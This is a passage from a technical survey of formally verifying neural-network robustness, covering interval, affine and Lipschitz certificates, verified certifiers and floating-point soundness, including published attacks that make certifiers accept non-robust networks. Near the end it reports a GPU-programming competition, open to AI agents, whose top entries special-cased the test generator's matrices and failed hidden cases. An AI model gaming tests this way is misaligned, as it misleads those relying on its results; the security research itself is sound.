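The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). For z ≤ 0, the ReLU is 0 and the line is at least 0 because z ≥ l. For z ≥ 0, the ReLU is z, and the line minus z is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is not negative because l is negative and z ≤ u. The lower line, αz, is at most z for z ≥ 0 and at most 0 for z ≤ 0.

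Propagation then keeps two affine functions of the input for every node, one below its value and one above. To bound a linear layer's output from below, it uses the earlier node's lower function for each positive weight and the upper function for each negative weight. At a ReLU, if L(x) ≤ z, then αL(x) ≤ αz ≤ ReLU(z), where the first step needs α ≥ 0. The upper line also has a positive slope, so the same reasoning works from above. These rules are again sound for single operators, and the induction along the graph works as before, with "lies between its two affine functions on every input in the box" in place of "lies in its range". At the end, an affine function reaches its minimum over the box when each coordinate is at the end of its range that makes the function smaller.

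The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take the same network at the input (2, 0) with a radius of 1.1. Now x₁ lies between 0.9 and 3.1, z₁ and z₂ range from −0.2 to 4.2, and both ReLUs are undecided. Using the same α for both,

```text
score  ≥  α(x₁ − x₂) + α(x₁ + x₂) − 1.7  =  2αx₁ − 1.7

α = 0      →   −1.7
α = 1/2    →   −0.8
α = 1      →   +0.1
```

Only the last choice proves robustness, but α = 1 isn't always best. If a ReLU's input ranges from −3 to 1, α = 1 gives a lower bound of −3 on the output, while α = 0 gives the true minimum of 0. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can search for good values without anyone having to trust the search.

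Affine bounds of this kind are called CROWN, after a method Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. In TorchLean, George and colleagues have proved the affine rules for some operators. Where no affine rule is available, they use constant bounds from the interval method, which are sound but looser. On 30 benchmark questions about fully connected networks for MNIST, interval propagation in Lean settled none in 6 seconds, and affine propagation settled 6 in about 23 seconds.

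### From scores to a certificate

The example's single score is already a margin, but a network with ten classes has ten scores to compare. If the lower bound on the score for class c is greater than the upper bound for every other class, then c has the highest score everywhere in the box. George and colleagues apply this check to their single-layer digit classifier. The classifier is correct on 349 of 360 test images, and the check certifies 318 of the 360 at a radius of 0.02. A certified image can still be misclassified, but at least 349 + 318 − 360 = 307 images must be both certified and correctly classified.

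A Lean program recomputes and compares the bounds for each image in about 0.03 milliseconds. George and colleagues call such a result "checked" and reserve "proved" for theorems that Lean accepts.

The 42 images without a certificate may still be robust, because bounding the scores separately has the same weakness as bounding z₁ and z₂ separately. Suppose one class scores 2x₁ and another 2x₁ − 0.1, with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1. The first score lies in [1.8, 2.2] and the second in [1.7, 2.1]. These ranges overlap, so the test fails, even though the first score is always 0.1 larger. Adding a linear step to the graph avoids this problem if the step subtracts one score from the other before any bounding. For a linear classifier, applying the interval rule to that difference gives the exact minimum margin.

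### The Lipschitz check

Interval and affine propagation start again for every input. A third method does most of its work once per network. It relies on a number L, the Lipschitz constant of the margin, such that the margin never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Distance here usually means ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the inputs to consider form a ball instead of a box. The check is a single inequality:

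```text
margin(x)  >  L · ε
```

If margin(x) > L · ε, then for any x′ within ε of x, margin(x′) ≥ margin(x) − L · ε > 0, so the prediction stays the same.

The remaining step is to find an L. The operator norm ‖M‖ of a matrix M is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. If a linear layer maps x to Mx + b and y to My + b, the biases cancel and the outputs differ by M(x − y), whose length is at most ‖M‖ times the distance between x and y. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the distance either. The last layer's margin between two classes is computed from the difference between their rows of weights, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this step multiplies distances by at most the length of that difference. L is the product of this length and the operator norms of the earlier layers' matrices.

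In the example, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂). The squared length of the result is 2x₁² + 2x₂², so the layer stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The output weights (1, 1) also have length √2, so L = √2 · √2 = 2. The margin at (1, 0) is 0.3 and L · ε is 0.2, so the check succeeds. With the same L, it succeeds for any radius below 0.15, which is the exact distance from (1, 0) to the nearest input with score zero, (0.85, 0).

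At other inputs, the bound from L is much too conservative. At (−1, 0) both ReLUs output zero and the score is −1.7, so the network predicts the second class with a margin of 1.7. The check certifies any radius below 0.85, while the nearest input with score zero is 1.85 away. The network's output doesn't change near (−1, 0), but L must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope anywhere.

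Deep networks make this worse, because the product is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the product for a normally trained network is usually so large that the certified radii are tiny. They describe a decade of work on networks designed for the check, most often by restricting each layer's constant to at most 1. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson instead estimate the constants during training and reward the network for margins large enough to pass. None of this works for standard attention layers, which most language models use, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

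The shape of the region matters too. A ball of radius 0.1 fits inside a box of the same radius, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. The corners of the box lie outside the ball, 0.1 · √n from the center for n inputs. With two inputs, that distance is about 0.141, and the Lipschitz check still covers the whole box because 2 · 0.141 is less than 0.3. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so a Euclidean certificate of radius 0.3 covers only a box of radius 0.3/28, or about 0.011.

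### A verified certifier

The check itself takes a few lines of code, which makes it practical to verify the program that performs it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did so in Dafny, which is not dependently typed. Their certifier first computes a bound L for every pair of classes, once per network, and afterwards checks individual predictions. The main part of its specification, slightly simplified, is:

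```text
method Certify(scores, ε, L) returns (ok)
   ensures: if ok is true, then for every network N and every input v
       with N(v) = scores and with L a valid set of bounds for N,
       every input u within distance ε of v gets the same class as v
```

The method receives only the scores, not the image, so the condition after `ensures` has to hold for every image that could have produced those scores. Tobler and colleagues proved that the certifier's code meets this condition, so a new network requires no new proof. Checking one prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing the numbers.

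The harder part is computing the operator norms. There is no exact formula for them, so programs approximate them, mostly by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, and then measures how much M stretches the result. The repeated multiplication turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. Every vector gives a stretch of at most ‖M‖, so the estimate approaches the true norm from below. It may never get close if the starting vector is at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch. An estimate that is too small makes L too small, and the certifier can then accept inputs it should reject.

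Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which replaces the matrix M by MᵀM again and again. It relies on two facts:

```text
‖M‖²  =  ‖MᵀM‖
‖M‖   ≤  ‖M‖_F  =  square root of the sum of all squared entries of M
```

Soundness needs only one direction of the first fact. The squared length of Mv is v · (MᵀM v), which is at most ‖MᵀM‖ times the squared length of v, so ‖M‖² ≤ ‖MᵀM‖. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to each row. After n rounds, one computes ‖·‖_F, known as the Frobenius norm, and takes the square root n times. The result is never below ‖M‖, whether one stops early or late. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the true norm is 2, and the two methods compare as follows, with power iteration started at (1, 1):

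| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Using ‖M‖_F directly, without the rounds, would also be sound. But Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that simple formulas of this kind overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 on the networks of Tobler and colleagues. Multiplying these overestimates across all the layers would make L at least ten thousand times too large, and the certifier would accept nothing.

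The entries of the matrices would soon become enormous, so the program rescales each matrix and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. It then adds back a bound on the norm of the truncated part, so the result is still an upper bound. It takes square roots by Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x by the average of r and x/r. The average of two positive numbers whose product is x is at least √x, so these averages never fall below the true root. All arithmetic uses exact fractions. Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny three standard theorems as axioms instead of proving them: the two facts above and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

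The certifier was tested on three networks trained by the method of Leino and colleagues. They classify images from MNIST (digits), Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), respectively. Each network has 8 to 12 hidden layers. None has biases, because the specification doesn't cover them yet. Each test set has 10,000 images.

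| Dataset | Radius | Correct | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

On MNIST, the certifier has little room to improve. Tobler and colleagues attacked the network with several standard methods and found a misclassified neighbour for about 2.5% of the images, so no sound certifier could exceed about 97.5% on this network. On CIFAR-10, the network limits the result. Unverified certifiers have reached 78.1% certified and correct at the same radius, using more advanced networks that this certifier cannot yet handle.

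Most of the 19 hours for CIFAR-10 is spent calculating with exact fractions. Murray does the matrix multiplications in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, tracks the rounding error, and proves in Rocq that the result is never below the true norm. This cuts the time to 19.5 seconds, but the Python program that does the computing is not verified. The Dafny program's specification treats the network as a function on real numbers, so rounding in the network can make a certificate false, and Murray found inputs for which this happens.

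### Flaws in an unverified certifier

Leino and colleagues released a certifier with their training method. Their approach was mathematically well founded, apart from power iteration, but Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the program certify predictions that were not robust.

The most damaging flaw involves a safeguard against dividing by zero. Power iteration rescales its vector to length 1 after every round, and the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing by it. This is harmless when the length is around 1, but when a layer has very small weights, the added number can exceed the length. The vector then shrinks from round to round, and the estimated norm comes out too small.

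To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without trying to make it robust. It classified 98.45% of the test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Because ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z)/2, the two changes cancel and the network behaves as before, but the certifier's estimate of L fell sharply. At a radius of 1.58, more than five times the radius in the table, it certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Anyone could publish such a network, and a user who ran the certifier on it would get an excellent score.

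Another flaw was in how the program handled ties. To decide whether a prediction is robust, it compared the highest score with the others, but it left out every class whose score equalled the highest, not just the winner. If all the scores were equal, it had nothing left to compare and certified the prediction at any radius. Yet an input with equal scores lies on the boundary between classes, where the smallest change can alter the prediction. Tobler and colleagues could find such inputs for all three of their networks by searching for an image whose scores were all zero. The remaining flaw was rounding, which made the program compute L = 0 for networks with extremely small weights and certify everything.

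Either programming mistake would have made the Dafny proof fail. The method that computes a norm must be proved to return at least the true operator norm, which is impossible for code that shrinks the vector. For the mistake with ties, the condition on `Certify` is false, because inputs on both sides of the boundary lie within any positive ε of a tied input. Ordinary tests were unlikely to expose either mistake, because normally trained networks rarely have such small weights or produce exactly equal scores.

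### Robust and wrong

A robust prediction can still be wrong, and Brau and colleagues note that a certificate then guarantees it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, the certifier accepted 46.12% of the 10,000 images, but only 35.95% were both certified and correct, so 1,017 images have a valid proof of robustness for the wrong class. In Murray's tests on a particle physics classification task, the real-number version of the check certified 82.88% of 500,000 cases, and about a fifth of all the cases were certified and wrong.

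Adding the correct class to the theorem cannot fix this, because the class is known only for images that someone has already labelled, such as test images. For new images, the network is used to find the class.

The distance in the definition may also have little to do with the changes that matter in practice, and a certificate does not cover changes larger than its radius. With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning a single MNIST pixel from black to white moves the image by a distance of 1, more than three times the certified radius of 0.3. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel moves the image even further because it changes many pixels along the digit's edges, though nobody would read the digit differently. Adding 1/255 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image brightens it too little for any viewer to notice, but moves it by about 0.217, which is more than the certified radius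 of 0.141.

A larger radius is not always better. Suppose a network's input is a table of medical measurements, and a change of 0.1 is noise in one column but separates two diagnoses in another. A ball of radius 0.1 allows the same change in both columns. If a patient is close to the dividing line, the correct diagnosis changes inside the ball, so a proof that the network's diagnosis stays the same there would show that it gets some of these patients wrong.

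## Does a proof about real numbers hold for floating-point code?

A 32-bit floating-point number, or float32, has 24 significant binary digits, which is about seven decimal digits. Between 524,288 and 1,048,576, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a program adds 0.01 to one million, the closest float32 number to the exact sum is one million itself, so the program stores that. Subtracting the million again leaves nothing:

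```text
real numbers:   (1,000,000 + 0.01) − 1,000,000  =  0.01
float32:        (1,000,000 + 0.01) − 1,000,000  =  1,000,000 − 1,000,000  =  0
```

A theorem about a network on the real numbers assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Applying the theorem to the deployed network requires a proven bound on the difference between the two results. Most machine-checked work on such bounds is in Rocq.

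### The rounding model

Numerical analysts describe rounding with a formula called the standard model. If a and b are float32 numbers and ∘ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, the computed result is

```text
fl(a ∘ b)  =  (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) + η        |δ| ≤ u = 2⁻²⁴        |η| ≤ 2⁻¹⁵⁰
```

as long as it does not overflow. The relative error δ is at most about six parts in a hundred million. The absolute error η matters only for results closer to zero than 2⁻¹²⁶, where the format has fewer significant digits left and no relative bound holds. For addition and subtraction, η is always zero.

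The rounding errors in the example are well within what this model allows. The sum is off by 0.01 in a million, a relative error of 10⁻⁸, and the subtraction is exact. But subtracting the million leaves a true answer of only 0.01, so the error is as large as the answer. Numerical analysts call this cancellation.

### What the Rocq libraries prove

Flocq defines floating-point numbers of any precision and their arithmetic, and proves that the standard model follows from these definitions. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, takes its 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers from Flocq (*Module Floats*), so a theorem about Flocq's numbers also applies to the C programs that CompCert compiles.

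CoqInterval provides a tactic that proves inequalities between real-valued expressions, for instance that eˣ − 1 − x stays below 0.006 for x between 0 and 0.1. Plain interval arithmetic gives poor bounds here because x occurs twice, and the interval bounds on the small network were poor for the same reason. *Proving Tight Bounds on Univariate Expressions in Coq* describes how to get tighter bounds by combining intervals with Taylor expansions, with every calculation done inside Rocq's logic.

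VCFloat bounds the rounding error of a whole formula automatically. Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, work through one step in the simulation of an oscillating spring:

```text
x + h · (v + (h/2) · (3 − x))        h = 1/32,   2 ≤ x ≤ 4,   −2 ≤ v ≤ 2
```

In principle every operation adds its own δ and η. But the subtraction 3 − x is exact, because the two numbers are within a factor of two of each other, and multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent. That leaves the two remaining additions, with relative errors δ₁ and δ₂. The main part of the total error is

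```text
|δ₂·x + δ₁·v/32 + δ₂·v/32|   ≤   (4 + 1/16 + 1/16) · 2⁻²⁴   ≈   2.459 × 10⁻⁷
```

The leftover terms come to less than 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the error is below one in four million, and CoqInterval's tactic finishes the proof. The user marks where in the formula a shortcut such as the exact subtraction should apply. Rocq accepts the shortcut only with a proof that it is valid, so a wrong mark makes the proof fail instead of producing a wrong bound.

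A layer of a neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so one wants a theorem for sums of any length. Kellison, Appel and colleagues (2023), in *LAProof*, proved one for the dot product a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ:

```text
fl(a · b)  =  a₁b₁(1 + δ₁) + … + aₙbₙ(1 + δₙ) + c

|δᵢ|  ≤  (1 + u)ⁿ − 1              |c|  ≤  n · 2⁻¹⁵⁰ · (1 + u)ⁿ      (float32)
```

The computer rounds each product once, then rounds again after each addition that includes it. There are at most n − 1 such additions, so each product is multiplied by at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Textbooks usually simplify the bound to n · u by dropping the smaller terms, but LAProof keeps them.

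Each unit in the first layer of an MNIST network computes a dot product with 784 terms, one for each pixel. In float32, the rounding error is at most (1 + 2⁻²⁴)⁷⁸⁴ − 1, or about 4.67 × 10⁻⁵, times the sum of the products' absolute values. Underflow adds at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁴³. When all the products are positive, the result is therefore accurate to within 0.005%. With 784 products of size 1 and mixed signs, the bound allows an error of 0.037, even if the exact sum is close to zero.

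Kellison and colleagues extended the theorem to matrix-vector products and then verified a C function that multiplies a vector by a sparse matrix (mostly zeros). They proved that the C function computes the same floating-point result as a model written in Rocq, and that the model's result is close to the exact one. Appel and Bertot recommend splitting the proof this way in *C-language floating-point proofs layered with VST and Flocq*, to keep reasoning about C separate from numerical analysis. The first proof still involved a numerical complication, because the C function skips the zero entries to save time, and 0 · y + s does not equal s if y is infinite. Kellison and colleagues therefore had to assume finite inputs and treat all non-finite results as equivalent.

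Lean is much further behind. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues searched about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib and found 13 on numerical methods, in two files. They have started a Lean library to fill the gap, with material from all 28 chapters of Higham's standard textbook on rounding error.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

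Rounding can make a robustness certificate false. According to Murray, Jia and Rinard first demonstrated this in 2020, against complete verifiers. A complete verifier answers every robustness question exactly, so it certifies inputs right up to the true decision boundary, with no margin for rounding error. Jia and Rinard looked for inputs almost exactly ε from the boundary, where a tiny numerical error can make a certificate false.

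The Lipschitz check overestimates how quickly the margin can fall, and this overestimate might be large enough to cover rounding errors. Murray examined whether it is for the Dafny certifier of Tobler and colleagues. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

Murray's first search started from a test image, used a standard attack to step across the decision boundary, and closed in on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance. He stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each of the three networks (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). In each counterexample, the certifier accepts a point and radius, but the float32 network assigns a different class to another point within that radius. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 at which Tobler and colleagues certify these networks.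 In 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds more coarsely, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

The second search was closer to normal use. For every certified test image, Murray looked for another image with 8-bit pixel values that was within the standard radius but classified differently. He found none on the three networks. A certificate fails only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed the margin by which the check passed plus the amount by which L · ε overestimates the real change. On normally trained networks, the rounding errors are far too small for this to happen. But the certifier doesn't check the rounding errors, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that they are small enough.

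Murray then let the attacker control the weights and used cancellation. He added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and chose output biases that subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two nearly cancel, and the small difference arises because a few units that used to output zero now pass their values on. Biases do not affect L, so the check remains valid over the real numbers and still passes. The specification of Tobler and colleagues covers only networks without biases, but the underlying Lipschitz argument also works for networks with biases.

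In float32, a hidden unit that used to output 1.23 now outputs about 1,000,001.23, which the computer stores as 1,000,001.25. The output layer multiplies these values by its weights and adds the results, with rounding errors proportional to their size. Subtracting the compensating bias removes the large offset but not the rounding errors. The gap between the computed and exact outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude.

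| Dataset | Added bias | Radius | Certificates refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certified test images, and they are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples. Murray confirmed each pair in exact arithmetic. A user would have little reason to suspect these networks from their accuracy. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the other two lost less than two percentage points.

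### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

The obvious repair is to find a Lipschitz constant for the floating-point network and use it in the same check. Murray points out that there isn't one, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. The function from the start of this section shows how:

```text
g(x)  =  (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000

g(0.03125)                        =  0
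g(the next float32 number up)     =  0.0625
```

Over the real numbers, g(x) = x and the Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, the graph of g is a staircase with steps 0.0625 high. One step occurs between 0.03125 and the next float32 number, which is only 2⁻²⁸ larger, so the output changes 2²⁴ times as much as the input. Because there are finitely many float32 numbers, g still has a Lipschitz constant in float32, but it is nearly 17 million, and no margin would exceed 17 million times ε.

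### Adding the rounding error to the check

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far the computed margin can be from the exact one. The argument goes from floating point to the real numbers at the perturbed input x′, applies the Lipschitz bound there, and returns to floating point at x:

```text
computed margin at x′
    ≥  exact margin at x′  −  E_ball
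    ≥  exact margin at x  −  L·ε  −  E_ball
    ≥  computed margin at x  −  E_centre  −  L·ε  −  E_ball
```

E_centre bounds the rounding error of the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input x′ within ε of x. If the last line is positive for every competing class, the floating-point network gives x′ the same class as x.

The two error terms come from following the network layer by layer. Murray computes r, a bound on the length of the exact vector of values leaving each layer, and D, a bound on its distance from the computed vector. For layer k of a ReLU network, with n inputs to that layer,

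```text
r₀  =  ‖x‖ + ε              D₀  =  0
rₖ  =  ‖Wₖ‖ · rₖ₋₁  +  ‖bₖ‖
Dₖ  =  (‖Wₖ‖ + κ·‖|Wₖ|‖) · Dₖ₋₁   +   κ·‖|Wₖ|‖ · rₖ₋₁   +   u·‖bₖ‖   +   (a tiny term for η)

κ   =  (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1
```

The entries of |W| are the absolute values of W's entries. The bound uses |W| because terms that cancel in a sum still contribute rounding error. The first part of Dₖ is the error from earlier layers, and the rest is new error from this layer. κ is the dot-product bound with one more rounding for adding the bias. ReLU adds no rounding error because its output is either zero or its exact input. Evaluating functions such as tanh does introduce rounding error, and the theory does not cover them yet. The starting value for the centre is r₀ = ‖x‖, without the ε.

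For the small network of the previous section at the input (1, 0), the old check required 0.3 > 2 · ε. With ε = 0.1, E_centre and E_ball are each about one millionth, so the new check passes easily, and the largest radius it can certify is about a millionth less than 0.15. If we add a million to both hidden units and subtract two million from the score, the two error terms grow to about 0.6 each, several times the whole margin, and the check fails.

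None of this holds if an intermediate value overflows. Murray therefore first checks, for every layer, that no product or sum can overflow. The check for layer k requires a bound on the computed values entering the layer, which is rₖ₋₁ + Dₖ₋₁, and the bound Dₖ relies on that check. Each check uses only bounds from the layer before, and D₀ is zero because the network receives the input exactly, so the reasoning is not circular.

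Murray proved in Rocq, on top of LAProof, that if these conditions hold, the network runs without overflow and predicts the same class for every float32 input within ε of x. The check rejects all the counterexamples from his searches. It certifies nothing at the standard radii on the networks with the huge biases.

### What the repair costs

The new check is stricter than the old one, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this reduction on the three networks of Tobler and colleagues and on three he trained himself. One of his networks classifies particle collisions from the HIGGS dataset, and the other two recognise handwritten characters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST to letters.

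| Network | Radius | Certified, real numbers | Certified, float32 | Certified, float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

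The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses barely one percentage point, so network size does not explain the loss. The error terms grow with the length of the input vector, while L · ε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST, so rounding error takes up a much larger share of the margin.

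The last column shows how much of the loss can be recovered by measuring. Before deployment, Murray also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, which has tiny rounding errors. The difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results at x, plus a proven bound on the 64-bit error, replaces the worst-case estimate at the centre of the ball. The 64-bit run also shows how large the values inside the network are at x, which gives smaller values of r and so tighter bounds for the whole ball. Because these values can be larger at other inputs, Murray adds the most that the Lipschitz bound allows them to change.

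Checking one input on a laptop takes 2 to 8 milliseconds without measurements and up to 16 milliseconds with them. The method certifies nothing at 16-bit precision, where the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, n · u is 1.5, so the bound allows errors larger than the terms themselves.

Murray compared the results with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich that propagates affine bounds and also accounts for floating-point execution. According to him, it is the only other public tool of this kind that people have shown to work on networks of this size. ERAN's own 32-bit mode verified 90.46% of the MNIST images but almost nothing on the other four image networks. For a fairer test, Murray altered ERAN so that it calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and allows for 32-bit rounding only in the network's multiplications. This leaves out some of the rounding, which favours ERAN. The figures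 here are for inputs that are both certified and correctly classified:

| Network | Murray, real numbers | Murray, float32 with measurements | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, float32 (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
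| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

ERAN widens its bounds at every multiplication, and the extra width builds up as it works back through the layers, while Murray subtracts a single amount from the final margin. ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a GPU. It had the easier task, because it certifies boxes and Murray chose boxes that fit inside the balls his own method certifies. But all these networks were trained for the Lipschitz check, which probably explains part of ERAN's poor results on some of them even over the real numbers. The losses within each method are therefore more informative than the totals, and with 64-bit networks neither method lost anything.

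### What has to be trusted

Murray's Rocq proofs assume the operator norm of a matrix instead of constructing it. One axiom states that the norm exists, and nine others give it standard textbook properties, such as ‖A + B‖ ≤ ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ and ‖AᵀA‖ = ‖A‖². According to the Rocq command that lists a theorem's assumptions, each numbered result depends only on some of these ten axioms and at most six from Rocq's standard library. Murray developed the proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. He audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself, because Rocq's kernel cannot check whether they are the right ones.

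A Python certifier of about 2,000 lines produced the figures in the tables, and nobody has proved that it implements the theorems. Murray checked that its real-number part exactly reproduces the Dafny certifier's output on the three image networks, but he relied on careful auditing for the new floating-point part. A bug there could make a certificate false even though the theorems hold.

The network must also run on arithmetic that follows the standard model. Murray found that TensorFlow does not quite do this. In float32 it replaces every result closer to zero than 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero, so its absolute error can be about 17 million times what the model allows, though that is still only about 10⁻³⁸. He therefore ran his networks one operation at a time with the Python library numpy, after testing that numpy follows the model. He also worked out larger constants that cover TensorFlow's behaviour,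 but only on paper.

### The order of additions

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In float32, adding one million, 0.01 and minus one million from left to right gives 0, but adding the million and its negative first gives 0.01. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this order dependence can make interval bounds invalid even when the verifier handles its own rounding correctly.

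Suppose the verifier adds the two millions first. They cancel exactly, and the resulting interval contains only 0.01 (or its nearest float32 value). The exact sum lies in the interval, so the verifier is sound by the usual standard. But if the deployed program adds from left to right, it returns 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is safe if the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows it. Many deployed networks have no such order, because a GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and can combine the partial results in a different order on each run.

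An attacker can use a floating-point sum that gives 0 in one environment and a positive number in another as a switch inside a network. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier the team tested. They note that Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the network use different precisions, whereas theirs works even at the same precision.

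Bounds on the distance to the exact sum can avoid the problem. The dot-product bound holds for any order of the additions, because no product takes part in more than n − 1 of them. By this pen-and-paper argument, Murray's check covers programs that change the order from run to run, but his Rocq proof covers only the left-to-right order that LAProof uses for dot products. For plain sums, Kellison and colleagues proved in Rocq that the bound remains valid when the terms are reordered. They also proved the dot-product bound for fused multiply-add, an instruction common on GPUs that computes ab + c with a single rounding. A bound that covers all orders is wider, so the check rejects networks with huge cancelling biases even when a particular order would be harmless.

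### TorchLean's two models of float32

Lean has a built-in float32 type that runs at hardware speed, but the kernel has no definition of its arithmetic and cannot prove anything about the results. George and colleagues therefore added two models to TorchLean. In the first, used for proofs, every operation computes the exact real result and then rounds it, as in the standard model, and lemmas add up the errors through a whole computation graph. The second, used for execution, works on the 32 bits of each number and includes infinities, the two signed zeros, and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0).

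They proved that the two agree on the basic operations as long as every result is finite:

```text
value of (x ∘ y in the bit-level model)  =  round(value of x ∘ value of y)
```

This lets someone prove an error bound in the first model and apply it to a run of the second. The bit-level model is very slow, though. When George and colleagues refined a small network that steers a physical system, a step that took PyTorch about 0.015 seconds took TorchLean around 1,212 seconds in this arithmetic. For the 30 benchmark questions about MNIST networks, they computed the interval and affine bounds with Lean's fast built-in numbers instead, so those results assume that rounding in this computation did not invalidate the bounds.

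Rocq's kernel, by contrast, can calculate directly with the processor's 64-bit floating-point numbers, and the Coq standard library states as axioms that these calculations agree with a bit-level definition. Using the processor this way is faster, but it adds the processor's arithmetic to the trusted base.

### GPU kernels

Neither of TorchLean's models describes what a GPU does, so it remains an assumption that its GPU programs agree with the Lean definitions. Proving this would require a formal account of the GPU's instructions and a proof about the actual program, comparable to what Kellison and colleagues did for a short C function. Nvidia's matrix library makes this harder because it chooses between several implementations of the same operation.

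Fused kernels, which carry out several operations in one pass to save memory traffic, also round at different points. FlashAttention processes the text in blocks, keeps running totals of exponentials, and rescales those totals whenever a later block contains a larger score. Over the real numbers, the rescaling factors cancel and the result equals ordinary attention. In floating point, each rescaling adds an error, so a proof of equality over the real numbers does not apply to the code. The standard model does not cover exponentials, so a proof about the code also needs an accuracy guarantee for the exponential function on the GPU that runs it. Murray leaves fused operators and hardware-specific kernels to future work.

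For now, people test GPU programs against a reference. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited a public competition, held in the summer of 2026, to write fast GPU programs for QR factorization, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two simpler ones. Participants could use AI agents, and the winning program ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls Nvidia's own routine. The top five programs had passed every accuracy test in the competition. Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran them on 1,050 test cases made with the organisers' generator, using the same accuracy requirements. The winner failed 155 cases, the other four failed between 3 and 357, and the baseline failed none. Four of the five programs contained special code for the kinds of matrices that the generator produces. One program checked four matrices from a batch and, if they matched a known pattern, processed only 768 of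 the 1,024 columns.

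## How large a network can be verified, and can an untrusted solver help?

Interval, affine and Lipschitz bounds are quick to compute, but they can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. However, its running time can double with every ReLU whose input sign it cannot determine in advance.

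### Splitting into cases

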